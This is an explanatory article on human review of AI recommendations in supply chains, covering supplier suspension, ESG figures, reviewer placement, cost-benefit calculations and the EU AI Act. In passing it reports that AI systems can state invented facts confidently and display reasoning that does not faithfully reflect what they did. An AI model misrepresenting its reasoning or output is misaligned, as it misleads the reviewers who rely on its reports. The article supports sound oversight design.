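# Human checkpoints for high-stakes AI decisions in supply chains

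## What a human checkpoint is and which supply-chain decisions it guards

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where an AI recommendation cannot take effect until a named person, the reviewer, has checked it. The reviewer can approve the recommendation or override it by changing or rejecting it. A sign-off is the reviewer's recorded approval, by which they take responsibility for the decision.

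Companies put human checkpoints into their supply chains because software now does much of the screening. A large manufacturer may buy from thousands of firms, and it has to check more than price and quality. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal and business commentary, also lists possible ties to terrorist organisations, cybercrime, forced labour and corruption. Software can scan the news for such ties, score each supplier and recommend which ones to drop. It can also draft parts of a company's published reporting on its own and its suppliers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The company remains responsible for the result. In the article's example, a retailer may face penalties if its AI system picks a supplier that fails to meet regulatory requirements, even if no employee approved the choice.

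David Vallejo, who heads the digital supply chain business at the software company SAP, told TechTarget that businesses still want a person involved when a decision touches several companies and affects promises to customers. He said that this person mostly approves decisions and does little hands-on work, while many lower-impact decisions can run "lights out", with nobody involved. SAP sells such systems, so this is a vendor's view. If he is right, the value of a human checkpoint depends largely on what approving involves.

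### From a satellite image to an appeal

Supplier disqualification is a buyer's decision to bar a supplier from bidding, suspend it or end the relationship. The cattle trade in the Brazilian Amazon is a good example because slaughterhouses there have signed agreements against deforestation, and several organisations have published how the monitoring works. The monitoring uses satellite images and written rules. Suppose a meat buyer adds an AI risk score to these.

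The process starts with audit reports, news stories, satellite images and sanctions lists, which are official lists of people and firms with whom the law restricts trade. People may have worked on this data before the buyer sees it. For example, in the Bolivian alert service of MapBiomas, a network that maps land use, software first removes deforestation alerts that earlier surveys have covered. Trained analysts then inspect the rest by eye, using monthly images with a resolution of 3.7 metres, and record why they discard any false positives.

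The buyer's model combines the alert with everything else on file and returns a score, say 87 out of 100. The software recommends suspension for scores above 80, a threshold the buyer set, and sends the recommendation to a reviewer in the purchasing department.

She still has to find out whether the land is the supplier's, whether the farm really sells to the company, and whether the clearing broke a law or only the buyer's own policy. Aidenvironment (2023), a research group that reports on deforestation at farms linked to large traders, described ten cases in which such questions mattered. For one farm, it rated its certainty about the link to the traders Cargill and Cofco as low. Cargill replied that in two of the ten cases it had negotiated with the farm or with farms nearby and had evidence that the clearing was legal. It also said it had since blocked one supplier with which it had negotiated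 in 2022. If Cargill was right about the two cases, a warning of deforestation there would have been correct, but a warning of *illegal* deforestation would have been a false flag, meaning a warning about something the supplier has not done.

*Detection Isn't Enough*, from the risk managers' association GARP, points out that somebody still has to contact the supplier, understand what is happening and lead the response.

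If the reviewer agrees with the software, she signs, and the purchasing system closes the supplier's account. Some institutions fix in advance whose job this is. For EU funds, the regulation reproduced in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Non-exclusion Document* gives the duty to exclude a firm to "the authorising officer responsible". A private buyer has to make its own arrangement and can easily get the order of events wrong. If the system freezes new orders as soon as the score passes 80, the suspension takes effect before anyone has opened the file, so the company's review comes too late to be a checkpoint.

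The next step is to notify the supplier. Supply Chain Connect's *How AI-Powered Risk Intelligence Is Transforming Supplier Management* advises buyers to explain to suppliers what they monitor and why. If a farmer learns the date and coordinates of the alert, rather than only that his risk rating is too high, he can respond with a permit, and someone other than the first reviewer can consider it on appeal.

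Blocked suppliers should also have a way to be unblocked. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, reports that federal prosecutors announced guidelines in 2026 for the control of indirect cattle suppliers, with technical criteria for both blocking and unblocking them. WWF-Brazil's *Minimum monitoring criteria for deforestation and conversion free DCF products* would require a blocked farmer to take the cleared land out of production, present a restoration plan and sign a contract not to clear any more. These conditions are sensible for a farmer who did clear the land, but a wrongly flagged farmer has nothing to restore and needs somebody to look at the evidence again.

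### From an electricity bill to a published figure

An ESG figure goes through a shorter process. Suppose a supplier reports that it used 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a year. The buyer's software multiplies this by an emission factor of 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gets 1,000 tonnes. The buyer purchases a fifth of the supplier's output, so it adds 200 tonnes to its own total. A language model writes the paragraph that reports the number, and a reviewer signs off on it. Before the company publishes the figure, an outside auditor may give limited assurance, which is a statement that its checks found no material misstatement. These checks are less extensive than a full audit.

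If the software mistakes the unit for kilowatt-hours, the 200 tonnes become 0.2, and the paragraph reads just as well.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes a comparable process at PwC Singapore, the accounting and consulting firm. Three AI agents draft sections of internal reports by retrieving source material and writing the text from templates. Specialists must treat the text as a first draft and check its accuracy, completeness and fit with established methods before anyone relies on it. In the emissions example, a reviewer who saw only the finished paragraph could improve the wording but would probably miss the problem with the kilowatt-hours, because she would need the electricity bill to catch it.

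### Scores, texts and actions

The software in these processes may be a scoring model, a language model or an agent, and the reviewer's work differs with each.

A scoring model turns a supplier's data into a number or a category. The reviewer can ask what went into the score and how often the same score proved right in the past, but the score alone doesn't explain why the supplier received it. Supply Chain Connect warns that models built on imperfect historical records may penalise companies unfairly.

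A language model produces or judges text. It can summarise an audit, assess whether a news story is about this supplier or another with the same name, or draft a paragraph on emissions. The reviewer gets reasons with the output, which make it easier to check but also easier to believe. IMDA cautions that the step-by-step reasoning an AI system displays may not faithfully explain what it did.

IMDA describes agents as systems that plan, decide and take actions over several steps towards a user's goal. An agent with access to the purchasing system could suspend a supplier, write to it and order from a competitor within hours. Mistakes also spread from step to step. In IMDA's example, an agent starts from an invented stock figure and later steps order far too much or too little. IMDA lists a way of working in which a person approves each action, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic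 AI* (2026) slightly overstates the difficulty when it calls this impossible for an agent on a long task. But IMDA too considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and it recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible steps such as payments and messages to outsiders.

### Approving, monitoring and full automation

People in the field usually say that a human is "in the loop", but the phrase has become vague. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that writers use it to suggest safety without examining what the oversight involves.

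Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. She is a "gate" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her, and a "switch" if the decision goes through unless she stops it. Suppose the software tells a reviewer on Monday that it has marked a supplier for suspension on Friday. If the suspension waits for her approval, she is a gate. If it goes ahead unless she objects, she is a switch, and the supplier could be suspended simply because she was on holiday that week. A well-known scale of automation places these two arrangements one level apart, treating the difference as one of degree. Baum and Laux object that the person's role differs in kind, and the holiday example suggests that they are right.

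A checkpoint is a gate, which makes it different from monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a cycle in which overseers gather information, assess risks and decide whether to intervene, for example by overriding an output or halting the system. They can also refer a problem to the developer. Someone who watches all the alerts might notice that every farm in one valley turned red in the same week and suspect the satellite feed. A reviewer who sees one file at a time probably would not. But monitoring has to happen early enough to stop a bad decision. Someone who reads the log after the suspensions have gone out can only change how the system treats later suppliers.

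Under full automation, nobody approves decisions or monitors them in time to intervene. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a scenario in which a ship detects a security risk in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around Africa, reallocates stock and renegotiates delivery dates within minutes. People may still set the limits beforehand and review overall results later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this being "over the loop" and notes that harm to individuals is discovered late as a result.

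One company can have several of these arrangements at once, even for a single score. If the threshold is 80, the supplier that scored 87 goes to a reviewer, while a supplier that scored 60 keeps selling without anyone's sign-off. The company has a human gate on exclusion but fully automates clearance. The reviewer can stop a false flag but cannot catch a violation the AI missed, because the AI sends the reviewer only the suppliers it flags.

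### What makes a decision high-stakes

People cannot review every AI decision, so companies have to choose which ones to check. Dayos, a software firm that IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its AI handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's sign-off. The last 10 per cent are the most dangerous and include security changes. They have no checkpoint because Dayos does not let the AI handle them.

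Severity and reversibility also matter in supply-chain decisions, where an action is hard to reverse once it creates obligations to others, as a contract or a sale does. A company also has to ask who bears the harm, because misjudging a supplier often hurts someone else, whereas mishandling its own password resets hurts the company itself.

It also matters whether the affected party can contest the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus on the official's judgement and neglect whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is about individuals, such as patients and job applicants. A multinational supplier with a legal department is better able than they are to contest a decision, but a family farm may not be much better off.

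The three errors that run through supplier screening and ESG reporting look quite different on these four marks.

| | Wrong exclusion | Missed violation | Misstated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Lost sales, possibly the whole business | Anything from a late permit to forced labour | Anything from a rounding error to a misleading total |
| Who bears it | The supplier and its workers | Workers and communities around the supplier; the buyer, if the breach comes out | Investors, customers and others who rely on the report |
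| Can anyone undo it? | In part: the buyer can readmit the supplier, but the income has gone | Often not | Mostly: the company can publish a correction, though readers may already have acted |
| Can the affected party contest it? | Yes, given notice and reasons | Hardly, as there is no decision to appeal against | Only with access to the underlying data |

Wrongly excluding a producer can affect far more than one contract. The Accountability Framework initiative's *Beef on Track supports sustainable sourcing in the Brazilian Amazon* describes rules under which a violation on any of a producer's local properties blocks that producer from selling to any slaughterhouse in the programme. The rule is meant to stop ranchers from selling cattle from a violating property through a compliant one, but it also means that one mistaken flag could close much of a regional market to a producer.

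Missed violations are harder to see than false flags. Slaughterhouses monitor only the suppliers they buy from, and *Cattle supply chain fidelity in the Brazilian Amazon* identifies this as the main reason the cattle agreements have had limited effect. Imazon explains that a farm that appears compliant may have received its animals from deforested land. A reviewer who approves that farm has read the file correctly, but the violation happened on a farm the file does not cover. An excluded supplier has reason to complain, but the people harmed further up the chain may never learn that the buyer had a screening system. A company that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore hear mostly about false flags and may conclude that its software is too strict.

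### Better decisions, and a person who answers for them

Companies want a checkpoint to improve decisions and to provide a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. A checkpoint can do either without the other, though *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) presents human involvement as a way to gain the benefits of AI while maintaining accountability.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. Participants with a single action left chose more accurately than everyone else, but they also felt less morally responsible for the crash that the researchers had built into the final round. Accuracy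 and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions.

This was a simulation in which the AI never ruled out the right answer until that last round, and feeling responsible is different from having to answer to a supplier or a court. Still, the result is relevant to how a company designs an approval screen. If every rejection means a day of paperwork and a talk with her boss, a purchasing manager who can click "approve" or "reject" may have no real choice but to approve.

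The opposite failure is rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without an examination that could have led to a different result. A reviewer who must clear 200 recommendations in a working day has about two minutes for each, which is too little to check a land title, so she will rubber-stamp them. Even when she has time, she may do the same because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. Every decision then has a named approver, but the review has not improved it. Baum and Laux hold that clicking "approve" in this way does not make a person an overseer.

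It is doubtful that the reviewer is accountable in a meaningful sense. Faas and colleagues use an account of moral responsibility in which a person must have helped to cause the outcome and understood enough about the situation. A reviewer who could do neither is closer to a scapegoat. PwC Singapore avoids some of this problem by dividing the responsibility. The specialist answers for reviewing the text, the team that built the system answers for its design and monitoring, and a "use case owner" answers for whether the company should use it for this purpose. A meat buyer could do the same. If the threshold of 80 was a mistake, the person to ask is whoever chose it, but the review record will identify that person only if the company wrote down their name as well as getting the reviewer's signature.

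## Where a checkpoint can sit and when it is worth its cost

The reviewer in the meat buyer's purchasing department sees a supplier's file after the software has scored it and before the suspension takes effect. The company could instead have her check the satellite alerts before the model uses them, review only the most serious cases, or review a few files drawn at random. This choice determines which of the software's mistakes she can see and how much of her time the work takes.

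### Placements and their blind spots

A person can start by reviewing what goes into the AI. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a restocking system, tried out with a large supermarket chain, in which six AI agents each handle one task: forecasting demand, watching stock levels, drafting purchase orders, dealing with suppliers, planning deliveries to shops and raising alerts. A supply chain manager reviews the demand forecasts that the later steps build on. If the ice cream forecast treats last summer's heatwave as normal, she can correct it once, before it turns into dozens of orders. Input review would also catch an electricity bill in the wrong unit or an outdated farm boundary. It would not catch bad conclusions drawn from good data, as when the software attaches an accurate news story to the wrong supplier.

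The same manager approves the finished purchase orders and delivery plans. Each order comes with a written reason for the choice of supplier. Output review can catch a mistake from any earlier step if the mistake is visible in the final order or plan. The manager is likely to notice an order for 40,000 yoghurts, but not an order for 400 when the shop needed 300.

The description of Flowr is unclear about whether orders wait for the manager's approval. One passage says the system never confirms a supplier order without a person's approval. Another says the ordering agent sends each draft to the manager and to the agent that contacts suppliers at the same time. Unless the second agent waits for her decision, suppliers will already have the orders when she approves them.

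A company could have someone approve every output, including decisions to clear a supplier. This is the highest of the four levels of human involvement that IMDA lists; at the lowest, an agent works alone and leaves a record for later audit. Approving every output would, in principle, put violations the AI missed in front of a reviewer. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it both the strongest and the slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. Even at two minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 suppliers would take one person more than eight working weeks.

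*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that software produce the risk score and named people approve the supplier. It argues that anyone can verify a score by comparing it with its inputs, whereas an approval commits the company. It cites accounts of Walmart's automated supplier negotiations, in which software negotiates within limits and the company controls both the limits and the approvals. The argument works for a score that counts matches on a sanctions list. It is weaker for a score that predicts whether a farm will clear forest next year, because nobody can tell from the inputs whether the prediction is right.

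Thresholds are a common way to save reviewers' time. In an example from *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a purchasing agent handles routine reorders alone but sends a multi-year exclusive contract above its limit to the procurement director, who sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that triggered the review. The agent in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) similarly pauses above a set amount until it receives an approval token, a digital record that a person agreed. A token that records neither who agreed nor the state of the system at that moment would prove little more than that someone approved, and the paper warns against such tokens.

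A money threshold sends large mistakes to a reviewer and lets small ones through. An agent that overpays by €300 on each of 1,000 orders can lose €300,000 without any order reaching a reviewer. Buyers can also split a large order into several small ones to avoid review. Order value is also a poor guide to harm, since a €2,000 order of gloves may come from a factory that uses forced labour. A severity threshold would send that order to a reviewer only if the software correctly classified it as severe.

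The company also has to decide what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives an approval request three possible outcomes: approved, rejected and timed out. After a timeout the system cancels or holds the action, so it can't go ahead just because the reviewer is away. When the action is suspending a supplier, though, "hold" could mean delaying the suspension, which lets the supplier keep selling during the review, or holding the supplier's new orders, which effectively suspends it without approval.

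Another option is to send people the cases where the AI seems unsure. In *AI Assurance* (2026), Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommend human review of any output whose automated quality score falls below a set limit. A company could also run the same file through the AI several times and refer it to a person if the answers differ. Either method will miss a mistake that the software makes consistently and with high confidence. Badagi and colleagues list confident hallucinations, meaning invented facts stated in an assured tone, among the failures that ordinary software testing does not detect.

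They therefore also recommend that people periodically review a random sample of all outputs, whatever their scores. A random sample can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to look for, though it finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. This review is a checkpoint only if the sampled decisions are held until someone has reviewed them; otherwise it is monitoring.

Under periodic guidance, a person reviews results every month or quarter and changes the AI's instructions, thresholds or data. *Agent-Native Applications* gives the example of an agent that, over a quarter, keeps accepting unusually thin margins from newly discovered suppliers. The remedy is to lower the agent's spending limit or require human review of new suppliers. Someone who approved those contracts one at a time might have found each acceptable. Periodic guidance comes too late to affect contracts already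 signed.

### A published rule set for a supply chain

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, add seven written rules to the supermarket system. Three of them bring in a person directly:

- The AI must never take an irreversible action without explicit human confirmation.
- A person must approve any order above $10,000.
- During a supplier disruption, a person must review every decision to replace one supplier with another, whatever its value.

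The last rule applies only while a disruption signal is active. It makes sense because a buyer facing empty shelves is in a hurry and may be dealing with a supplier it hardly knows.

The first two rules overlap. The paper lists purchase orders among its examples of irreversible actions, so on a literal reading a person must confirm every order and the $10,000 threshold has no effect. A company that wants small orders to go through automatically has to explain why they count as reversible, perhaps because the supplier accepts cancellations within a day. Other companies will probably have the same problem, since few actions that affect outsiders can be fully reversed.

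The system puts the rules in each agent's instructions. Before an agent acts, its language model must identify the action, read the rules that apply and reason about whether they allow it. The model must then proceed, revise the plan or refer the case to a manager. It should refer the case if a rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it cannot tell whether the rules allow the action. The manager receives a description of the action, the rule that triggered the referral and the model's reasoning.

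To test this, the researchers ran four situations ten times each, varying the wording. The system made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. When an agent wanted to place a $45,000 order, the system decided correctly in nine of ten runs. In the other, the model retrieved the right rules but still reached the wrong decision. All ten runs of a supplier disruption correctly ended in a referral.

Bandara and colleagues stress that all 19 referrals were justified, so the system wasted none of the manager's time. But for a checkpoint, a missing referral is worse than an unnecessary one, because nobody will look at the order. Ordinary code can enforce a spending limit without a language model. It can compare 45,000 with 10,000 and get the same answer every time, and the paper recommends a fixed check like this where a company needs certainty.

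The test covered only the agents' decisions. The manager approves the $45,000 order in the paper's scenario, but the test did not measure whether she would have noticed a wrong quantity or an inflated price. *Agent-Native Applications*, *Beyond Task Success* and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* likewise describe how a system should behave. All these designs show where people are meant to intervene, but not whether intervening improves decisions, which would take experiments with real reviewers to establish.

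### When a review pays for itself

Even without such experiments, a company can work out how good a reviewer would have to be. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss to the company or others if the company acts on a wrong recommendation, and *d* the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation. On average, she saves *p · d · L* per recommendation.

She can also do damage. With probability *s* she overturns a recommendation that was right, which causes a loss of *M*. Since the recommendation is right with probability 1 − *p*, this costs (1 − *p*) · *s* · *M* on average. Her time and the delay cost *c*. The review pays when

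**p · d · L > (1 − p) · s · M + c**

The reviewer needs to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. People who argue for a checkpoint tend to think of the left-hand side, where she catches the machine's mistakes, but a reviewer who overrides readily will overturn many good recommendations (a high *s*) as well as many bad ones (a high *d*). If *d* equals *s*, she overturns both equally often, and overriding recommendations at random at the same rate would work just as well.

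### An illustrative example with 10,000 suppliers

In a hypothetical example, a buyer has 10,000 suppliers, 100 of which (1%) violate its rules. Its software flags 90% of the violators and 5% of the other suppliers, and recommends suspending every supplier it flags. That gives 585 flags, of which 90 are correct and 495 are false.

About 85% of the software's flags are false, although it wrongly flags only 5% of compliant suppliers. Compliant suppliers outnumber violators by 99 to 1, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones even though the software flags 90% of violators.

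Suppose a wrongful suspension costs €50,000 (*L*), keeping a violator costs €200,000 (*M*), and each review costs €200 (*c*). A careful reviewer overturns 80% of false flags and 10% of correct ones. A nominal reviewer overturns 5% of each.

| | Careful reviewer | Nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False flags corrected, out of 495 | 396 | about 25 |
| Loss avoided | €19,800,000 | €1,237,500 |
| Violators let back in, out of 90 | 9 | 4 or 5 |
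| Resulting loss | €1,800,000 | €900,000 |
| Cost of 585 reviews | €117,000 | €117,000 |
| Net gain | €17,883,000 | €220,500 |
| Net gain per flag | about €30,570 | about €377 |

Both reviewers pass the test, even though the nominal reviewer has shown no judgement, since her *d* and *s* are equal. She passes only because acting on the average flag in this example does more harm than good. If the buyer suspended all 585 suppliers, the wrongful suspensions would cost €24.75 million. If it ignored every flag, the 90 violators would cost €18 million. With the nominal reviewer, the total is still about €24.5 million, so the company would do better to switch the software off, or even to use a reviewer who rejected every flag unread.

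The inequality compares a review with no review, so a company should also compare it with other remedies. The company could raise the threshold for a flag, buy better data, or have the software request documents from a supplier before recommending suspension.

The nominal reviewer is worth less when the software improves. Suppose the software wrongly flags only 2% of compliant suppliers, or 198 of them. The careful reviewer still produces a net gain of about €6.1 million, but the nominal reviewer now causes a net loss of about €463,000, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and wrongly overturns as many correct flags as before. A checkpoint that once paid for itself may therefore stop doing so after a company improves its model.

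The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Most of the €50,000 falls on the supplier, which loses its sales. If the buyer counts only its own cost of finding a replacement, say €5,000, the careful reviewer's net gain in the original example drops from nearly €18 million to €63,000. Careful review then barely breaks even for the buyer, although the suppliers lose as much as before. *L* should therefore include any harm the decision does to outsiders.

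### The suppliers that nobody reviews

The software missed 10 of the 100 violators, and they are among the 9,415 suppliers without a flag. Even a perfect reviewer of flags, with *d* at 100% and *s* at zero, would clear every innocent supplier she reviewed but never see those ten, so they would continue selling.

The buyer could also have the reviewer check all the cleared suppliers. For these files the losses are reversed, so a wrong clearance costs €200,000 and a wrong override, which suspends a compliant supplier, costs €50,000. The chance that a clearance is wrong is only about 0.1%. Even if the reviewer caught 80% of the missed violators, she would save an average of about €170 per file, before subtracting losses from compliant suppliers she suspends by mistake. This is less than the €200 each review costs.

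A random sample is cheaper but finds little. A sample of 300 cleared suppliers would contain 0.3 violators on average, and about 72% of such samples would contain none. Finding no violators is also weak reassurance, because even if the software had missed 90 violators instead of 10, about one sample of 300 in twenty would contain none.

The sample is more useful for detecting large failures. If a broken data feed had hidden 200 violators among the cleared suppliers, a sample of 300 would contain about six of them, enough to start an investigation. At €200 a file, the sample costs €60,000. The company should view this as spending to learn how often its software misses violations rather than to catch particular suppliers.

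The company can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where it suspects trouble. If five of the ten missed violators were among 500 suppliers in one region, a sample of 300 from that region would include three of them on average. Some of the sample should still be random, because the company can only target the risks it already knows about.

### Choosing what the reviewer looks at

So far the reviewer has read whole files. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) study whether she can judge only parts of a file and leave the rest to the AI. They call the choice of parts "dispatching".

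In one model, a decision depends on several factors. The AI scores all of them cheaply. Human judgements are better but expensive, so the company can afford them for only a few factors. A statistical model then predicts the outcome from all the AI scores and the few human judgements. The best factors to send to a person are those where a human judgement most reduces the average squared error of this prediction.

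If the relationships are linear and the company uses the same selection for every file, the value of asking a person about one factor comes down to a simple product:

**value of asking = β² · V**

Here *V* is the residual uncertainty, the variation in human judgements on this factor that the AI scores cannot predict. The coefficient *β*, which Tan and colleagues call predictive relevance, measures how strongly that variation affects the outcome. The question isn't worth asking if either *V* or *β* is zero.

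The size of the gap between an AI's scores and an expert's is a bad guide to where the expert should look. Suppose an AI scores suppliers on finances and on working conditions. Its financial scores are always ten points too high, but they rank suppliers exactly as an expert would. The company can subtract ten points without consulting the expert, so *V* is zero. On working conditions, the AI gives nearly everyone about 70, while inspectors' scores range from 20 to 90. Human judgement adds a great deal there, provided that working conditions matter to the decision.

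Tan and colleagues tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided the reviewers' task into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and had three inexpensive language models score each aspect. The goal was to predict the average score a paper's reviewers gave it on a ten-point scale.

When asked directly for an overall score, GPT-5-mini missed the reviewers' average by about 1.87 points. It also recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model built on GPT-5-mini's ten aspect scores did better, with an average error of about 0.70 points.

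Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects reduced the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten aspects without the AI scores. With the other two language models, the error using three aspects was within 0.004 and 0.013 points of the error from the full human review. When humans judged only two or three aspects, choosing those aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger. Choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers would probably disagree most also did clearly worse.

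The formula picked originality, significance, and the strength of the claims and evidence for every paper, and a fixed checklist of those three aspects did just as well. This is encouraging for buyers, because a checklist is much easier to run than a system that chooses what a person should examine for each supplier. But Tan and colleagues present the result as a finding about their data, and a fixed checklist may not be the right choice for assessing suppliers.

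The results are also probably better than the method would achieve in live use, which the study didn't test. The researchers used a language model to extract the human judgements from old reviews, and the same reviewers had written the overall scores that the method was predicting. When the team took the judgements from one reviewer and predicted the average score of the others, three aspects still gave 89 to 94% of the improvement that all ten would have given. This makes the result more credible, but the method was still predicting human opinion, whereas whether a supplier used forced labour is a matter of fact. To estimate *β* and *V*, a buyer would need past files with full human judgements and reliable outcomes, and it seldom has either for suppliers it cleared without an inspection. Tan and colleagues also don't claim that their method saves hours, since a reviewer may have to read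 most of a document to judge three aspects of it.

The method can also miss factors that reviewers rarely mention. It never selected ethics and societal impact, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned the subject and *V* is close to zero where human judgements hardly vary. Forced labour could drop out of a supplier review in the same way if inspectors recorded it in only a few files. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation choose such factors in advance and always have a person evaluate them. In their data, this added one human judgement per paper and barely changed the accuracy. They also recommend full reviews of a random fraction of cases, because otherwise no one would examine the AI's errors on the remaining factors.

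The order in which a reviewer takes cases also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a manager whose purchasing agents each lack a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Each agent can search old orders, ask the manager or work on other parts of its task. The manager answers one question at a time and is not always available. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone gives the best order, because answering one question delays all the others.

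They therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and use this to decide who asks and whom the manager answers. In 864 simulated cases, this cut total costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model accounts for the manager's limited time but not for errors in her judgement, because it assumes that her answers are always correct. Since tasks can delay one another, *c* in the decision rule should include the cost of the delay when a trivial approval holds up an urgent one, as well as the €200 on the reviewer's timesheet.

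Staffing can also affect which cases reach a person. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents refer cases to people when staff are short. That is reasonable for dinner reservations, but if a buyer did the same with supplier suspensions, a farmer's chance of a human review would depend on how many people were at work that week.

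### Which decisions need a sign-off and which a sample

Supplier disqualification warrants a mandatory sign-off because false flags are likely to be common wherever violations are rare, a wrongful exclusion does serious harm, and there are few enough flags for people to handle. In the example, careful review would still be worth its cost at €30,000 a file, so the buyer should give reviewers ample time. If a nominal review costs €200 and a careful one, with calls to the supplier and a check of the land title, costs €2,000, the careful one is much better value.

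The same reasoning applies to long exclusive contracts and other large commitments that the company cannot easily leave. Delay may itself be expensive when a company has to replace a supplier during a disruption. A buyer could have a person approve a list of alternative suppliers in advance and require a new sign-off only for a supplier that isn't on it. This would be looser than the supermarket rule, and it is safe only if the list is recent.

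A reviewer should also sign off on published ESG totals, because there are few of them and many people rely on each. Someone who sees only the total would not catch the kilowatt-hour mistake, so the reviewer should also see the source documents for the largest contributions and for a random sample of the rest.

Sampling suits decisions that are numerous, usually right and easy to correct, such as routine reorders and most individual entries in an emissions spreadsheet. It is harder to justify for supplier clearances, because a missed violation can be grave and irreversible. The only reason to sample them is that nobody can carefully review 9,415 files to find ten violators. The buyer should sample high-risk regions and products more heavily, and a person should always assess the evidence on forced labour and any other harm the company has decided never to leave to a score.

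All of this assumes that the company roughly knows its reviewers' *d* and *s*. It can estimate them by planting known errors in the review queue. If the two are nearly equal, requiring more sign-offs will not help. The company should instead give its reviewers more time and better evidence, or stop the software from recommending suspensions.

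## What the law requires a person to decide

In some cases the law requires a person to make the decision, or at least to be able to change it, whether or not careful review is worth its cost. Most of these cases concern individuals or public contracts. As of December 2026, no general EU or US rule requires a private buyer to have a person approve the suspension of a supplier that is a company. If the meat buyer has its reviewer approve such suspensions, that is the company's own choice.

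### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

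- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who needs her manager's permission to reject a recommendation would probably lack the necessary authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell individuals when it uses a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III to make or support decisions about them.

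These duties fall short of a checkpoint because they don't generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, and Article 26 lets the deployer organise the oversight within the provider's instructions. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has its own exceptions for police and border authorities. A company could therefore often comply by using what Baum and Laux call a switch, instead of the gate that a checkpoint requires.

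None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave these dates on 3 December 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of them, on quality management.

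If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the new date, the Act covers that system only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### Whether supplier screening is high-risk

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, but it does not list screening corporate suppliers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) trethe list as exhaustive. If a listed use refers to "natural persons" (human beings, not companies), the guidelines exclude systems intended only to assess companies from that use, such as software that rates companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets.

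The meat buyer's score for a ranching company is therefore not high-risk under the Act, even if a wrong score would bankrupt the ranch. The Act sorts systems by their purpose and the people they affect, so a company cannot use the Act's list of high-risk systems to determine which supplier decisions are high-stakes.

The high-risk class is harder to apply to sole traders. The employment area includes "access to self-employment", which the Commission reads as covering freelancers and independent contractors who depend on assignments for their living. If a publisher uses software to rank photographers by reliability, the software selects people and would be high-risk. Comparing the photographers' offers on price and delivery date is instead tender evaluation. The Commission would leave tender software outside the high-risk class, even though some bidders may be sole traders, as long as it does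 not in effect select, exclude or evaluate the person behind the offer.

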